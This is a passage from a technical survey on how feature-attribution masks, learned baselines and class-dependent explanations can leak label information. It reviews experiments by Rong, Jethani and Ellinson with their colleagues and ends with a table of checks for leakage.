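A retrained classifier can still classify every image with the grey patch correctly, because the patch is where the object was. A perfect attribution would then get the worst possible result on a Deletion test.

Rong and colleagues measured the effect on real images by computing masks for CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods and training a ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for a classifier trained on full images. A second, smaller network identified, with almost no mistakes, which pixels the test had replaced with the global mean, so the mitigator was close to zero. Masks that predict the class make accuracy after retraining a poor measure of the information left in the pixels. They aren't necessarily bad explanations, since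 the evidence for different classes is usually in different places.

Rong and colleagues reduced the leakage by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. The method solves for all the removed pixels together and adds a little noise, which makes the replacements harder to recognise. With the fixed mean, the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first had almost no correlation with those from removing the least relevant first (−0.01), but with the new replacement the correlation rose to 0.61.

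Values estimated from the remaining pixels depend on the input, so they don't meet Li and Janson's requirement that the replacement be independent of it. A learned constant meets this requirement, but it is as easy to recognise as any other fixed value unless it is common in the data.

### Baselines as a code

Rong and colleagues' classifier learned to use information from the masks during retraining, but the network that an attribution method explains has normally not been trained on masked inputs. A mask's shape can still affect such a network if it resembles something the network recognises. For example, grey patches on a blank white page could form a 7 even though none of the unmasked pixels belongs to a digit.

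More systematic leakage arises when a method trains the choice of variables together with the prediction. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study this leakage in methods with a selector, which chooses a few variables for each input, and a predictor, which estimates the output from those variables and replacement values for the rest. They analyze switch features, which affect the output only through the range their value falls in. For instance, temperature is a switch feature if a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on iced drink sales above it.

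The temperature matters every day, but the selector can omit it on all warm days if the predictor learns to treat a replaced temperature as "warm". The predictions stay as good, and the selector uses one variable fewer on those days. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this solution therefore scores better than the correct one on the usual objective, which combines prediction error with a penalty on the number of variables. The method can wrongly omit the switch feature on a share of inputs at least as large as the probability of that feature's most common range. Training may still fail to find the incorrect solution.

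In their experiments, the sign of one variable, the switch, determined which formula produced the label, and both signs were equally likely. INVASE and L2X, which train the selector and predictor together, identified the switch as important in about 51 and 58 percent of cases, respectively. REAL-X, which first trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs, identified it every time. INVASE found between 83 and 90 percent of all the important variables in these tests, and correcting only its mistakes on the switch would have raised this to at least 99.8 percent.

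A learned baseline can create the same code in a network with fixed weights. Suppose a network's log-odds are 4x₁, where x₁ is equally often 1 and −1. The baseline value is 1 for all inputs, and the mask predictor hides x₁ only when it is 1. This preserves the output while hiding x₁ for half of the inputs, so a preservation objective prefers it to always keeping x₁. But x₁ then receives a score of 0 for those inputs, although nothing else affects the output. The information leaks through the choice of when to use the baseline, since the baseline itself is a shared constant.

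### Explanations computed for a given class

Leakage can also enter through the class being explained. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) distinguishes class-dependent methods, which compute scores for a chosen class, from class-independent methods, which compute them from the input alone. If the chosen class is the true label, the scores can favour variables that support it and hide those that contradict it.

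If an explanation chooses variables based on the true label, a few variables can predict that label better than the full input does. For example, suppose x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability x₁/2 + 1/4. The explanation keeps x₁ if it makes the true label more likely than not, and x₂ otherwise. At x₁ = 0.2, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35. If the label is 1, the explanation shows only x₂, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. If the label is 0, it shows only x₁, which gives label 0 a probability of 0.65, the same as the full input does. On average, the log-likelihood of the true label is −0.55 with one variable, which is higher than the −0.65 with both.

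Class-independent methods cannot produce such an increase on average. Jethani and colleagues derive this from the data processing inequality, which states that processing an input cannot add information about the label. A shorter argument also covers learned baselines. Let F(y | x) be the true probability of label y given x, and let r(y) be the probability that any predictor assigns to y from the masked sample. If the scores, mask and baseline all come from x alone, r is a single distribution for each x, and

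$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\ln F(y \mid x) - \ln r(y)\bigr] = D_{KL}\bigl(F(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,r\bigr) \ge 0$$

The expected log-likelihood on the masked sample therefore cannot exceed that of the full input. But if the mask depends on the label, r is no longer a single distribution. In the example at x₁ = 0.2, the two probabilities that the explanation produces for the true label, 0.5 and 0.65, sum to 1.15.

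The result depends on several assumptions:

- F is the true distribution of the labels, not the output of a trained network. Masking can improve a network that makes mistakes.
- The method does not use the label of the input it explains, either for the scores or for the baseline.
- The comparison averages over the possible labels, so the probability of one label can still rise.

The bound also does not guarantee that masking has removed anything. A baseline that copies the input reaches the bound exactly, because the masked sample is then identical to the original.

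Using the network's predicted class instead of the true label makes the method class-independent, since the prediction is a function of the input. The bound then holds, but an explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model predicts death with 52 percent probability and the highlights contain only evidence for that outcome, the clinician may miss facts that would affect the patient's care.

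They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. To score each subset of variables, they trained a separate network on randomly masked inputs. When the seven class-dependent methods used the true label, many of them selected subsets that predicted it better than the full input did, on all three data sets. Subsets from their own class-independent methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, did better than the full input only slightly and only in some cases. Because the theorem rules out a real increase for these methods, their excess indicates the size of the scoring network's errors. The excess was larger for the class-dependent methods, which suggests that most of theirs was leakage.

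When the predicted class replaced the true label, the class-independent methods scored higher on average for the recordings and photographs. Two class-dependent methods, LIME and SHAP-S, scored best on the discharge summaries. Jethani and colleagues also consider class-dependent scores legitimate when the class is the same for every input, such as when finding which parts of molecules help to stop bacteria growing.

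### How far the safeguards reach

Using the same constants for all inputs prevents the baseline from encoding an individual input. The constants can still favour the common class, and the code in the example with log-odds of 4x₁ is still possible.

An objective without labels, such as Li and Janson's, prevents the baseline from fitting the labels directly. SHAP-KL goes further by avoiding the choice of a class in the scores as well. Its value function is

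$$v(x_S) = -D_{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_S)\bigr)$$

where f is the network's full set of class probabilities. (Jethani and colleagues use a network trained on masked inputs for f.) In the example where 90 percent of predictions are positive, the scores under this value function still sum to 0.105 for a positive input and 2.303 for a negative one, because the objective preserves the class frequencies along with everything else.

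Fitting the baseline on one set of inputs and explaining another would reveal DiffMask's failure on a single sentence, because a baseline fitted to one positive text would push a fully masked negative text towards "positive". But if 90 percent of the predictions in both sets are positive, this test doesn't reveal the problem, because a constant that favours the positive class performs equally well on both. The test also doesn't detect a generator that has learned to copy its input, since it can copy new inputs too.

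Another safeguard for learned baselines, suggested by REAL-X, is to fit the baseline with random masks and freeze it before learning the masks. In the example with log-odds of 4x₁, the constant that minimises the loss under random masks is 0, which gives both classes equal probability. Hiding x₁ would then raise the loss by about 0.60 nats for every input, more than DiffMask's margin of 0.5. This works because the two classes are equally common. With a 90–10 split, the constant would again favour the majority class.

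Ellinson and colleagues avoid fixed replacement values with a method also called Hide&Seek. Ideally, the method would draw the missing values from their conditional distribution given the kept variables. They argue that the masked sample would then have the same distribution as the original data, so the predictor could not distinguish replaced values from original ones. In practice, the method draws each value from its marginal distribution. Its median accuracy on the switch variable was 100 percent, and its average stayed above 99.4 percent even when the correlation between every pair of variables was 0.9.

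The argument for conditional draws holds if the set of kept variables is fixed, but a selector chooses the set from the input. Suppose again that x₁ is equally often 1 and −1, and that the selector hides it only when it is 1. With no other variables, the conditional distribution is a fair draw between 1 and −1. The masked sample is then −1 in three quarters of cases, and it is 1 only if the original value was 1. The masked sample therefore carries some information about x₁ through the selector's choice. It carries less than it would with a constant baseline of 1, which preserves x₁ in every case, because the random draw is wrong in a quarter of cases.

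Making the draws depend on the mask as well would restore the original distribution, but in this example every draw would then be 1, the value the mask was supposed to hide. A masked sample can therefore be realistic and still leak information. Ellinson and colleagues recognise a related problem with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the variables that preserve their correlations. The theory behind knockoffs requires a set of variables chosen without reference to the data. In the group's tests, knockoffs performed no better than marginal draws.

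### Checks for leakage

Several published checks can be adapted to learned baselines. The proposals in the table are new and untested.

| Check | What it can detect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the masks alone | Class information in the mask | Published by Rong and colleagues |
| Train a network to find the replaced values | Whether the masked sample reveals the mask | Published by Rong and colleagues |
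| Compare the label's likelihood on a subset with that on the full input | Scores that use the true label | Published by Jethani and colleagues |
| Add a switch variable to synthetic data | A mask that serves as a code | Published by Ellinson and colleagues |
| Compare the output on the baseline alone with the class frequencies | A constant that favours one class | Proposal |
| Predict the label from the baseline alone | Replacements that depend on the input or label | Proposal |
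| Swap baselines between inputs | Replacements that depend on the input or label | Proposal |
| Apply one input's mask to an input of another class | A network that responds to the mask's shape | Proposal |

To test whether the baseline carries information about the label, one can train a classifier on the replacement values b(x) alone and evaluate it on new inputs. If it does better than always guessing the most common class, the baseline carries such information. A classifier trained on a constant shared by all inputs cannot do better than that guess, even if the constant favours one class.

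The result is harder to interpret when a generator fills in missing values from the kept variables. The generated values may indicate the class without using any of the masked pixels, as in Picard and colleagues' husky example. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on the kept variables alone and another on the kept variables plus the baseline. If the generator never receives the masked values and its random draws are independent of them, the baseline should add no information beyond the kept variables and the mask.

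Swapping baselines between inputs tests whether the replacement values influence the network's prediction. The test keeps an input x and its mask but uses the baseline learned for another input x′. Suppose the network predicts "positive" for x and "negative" for x′. If the swap changes the prediction for x to "negative", the replacement values influence the predicted class. Swaps between inputs with the same prediction can then show whether the baseline carries information about the class or the individual input. If all inputs in a class share one baseline, these swaps would leave the prediction unchanged, but swaps between classes could reverse it. A baseline fitted to one input might fail to preserve the prediction in both kinds of swap.

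Swapping replacement values between series can change the network's output even without leakage. In a time series with regular spikes, values generated for another series may put a spike at the wrong time, and the network may respond to the irregular timing. Shifting the replacement values to align the spikes before swapping would help to separate the effect of mistimed spikes from the effect of information about the class.
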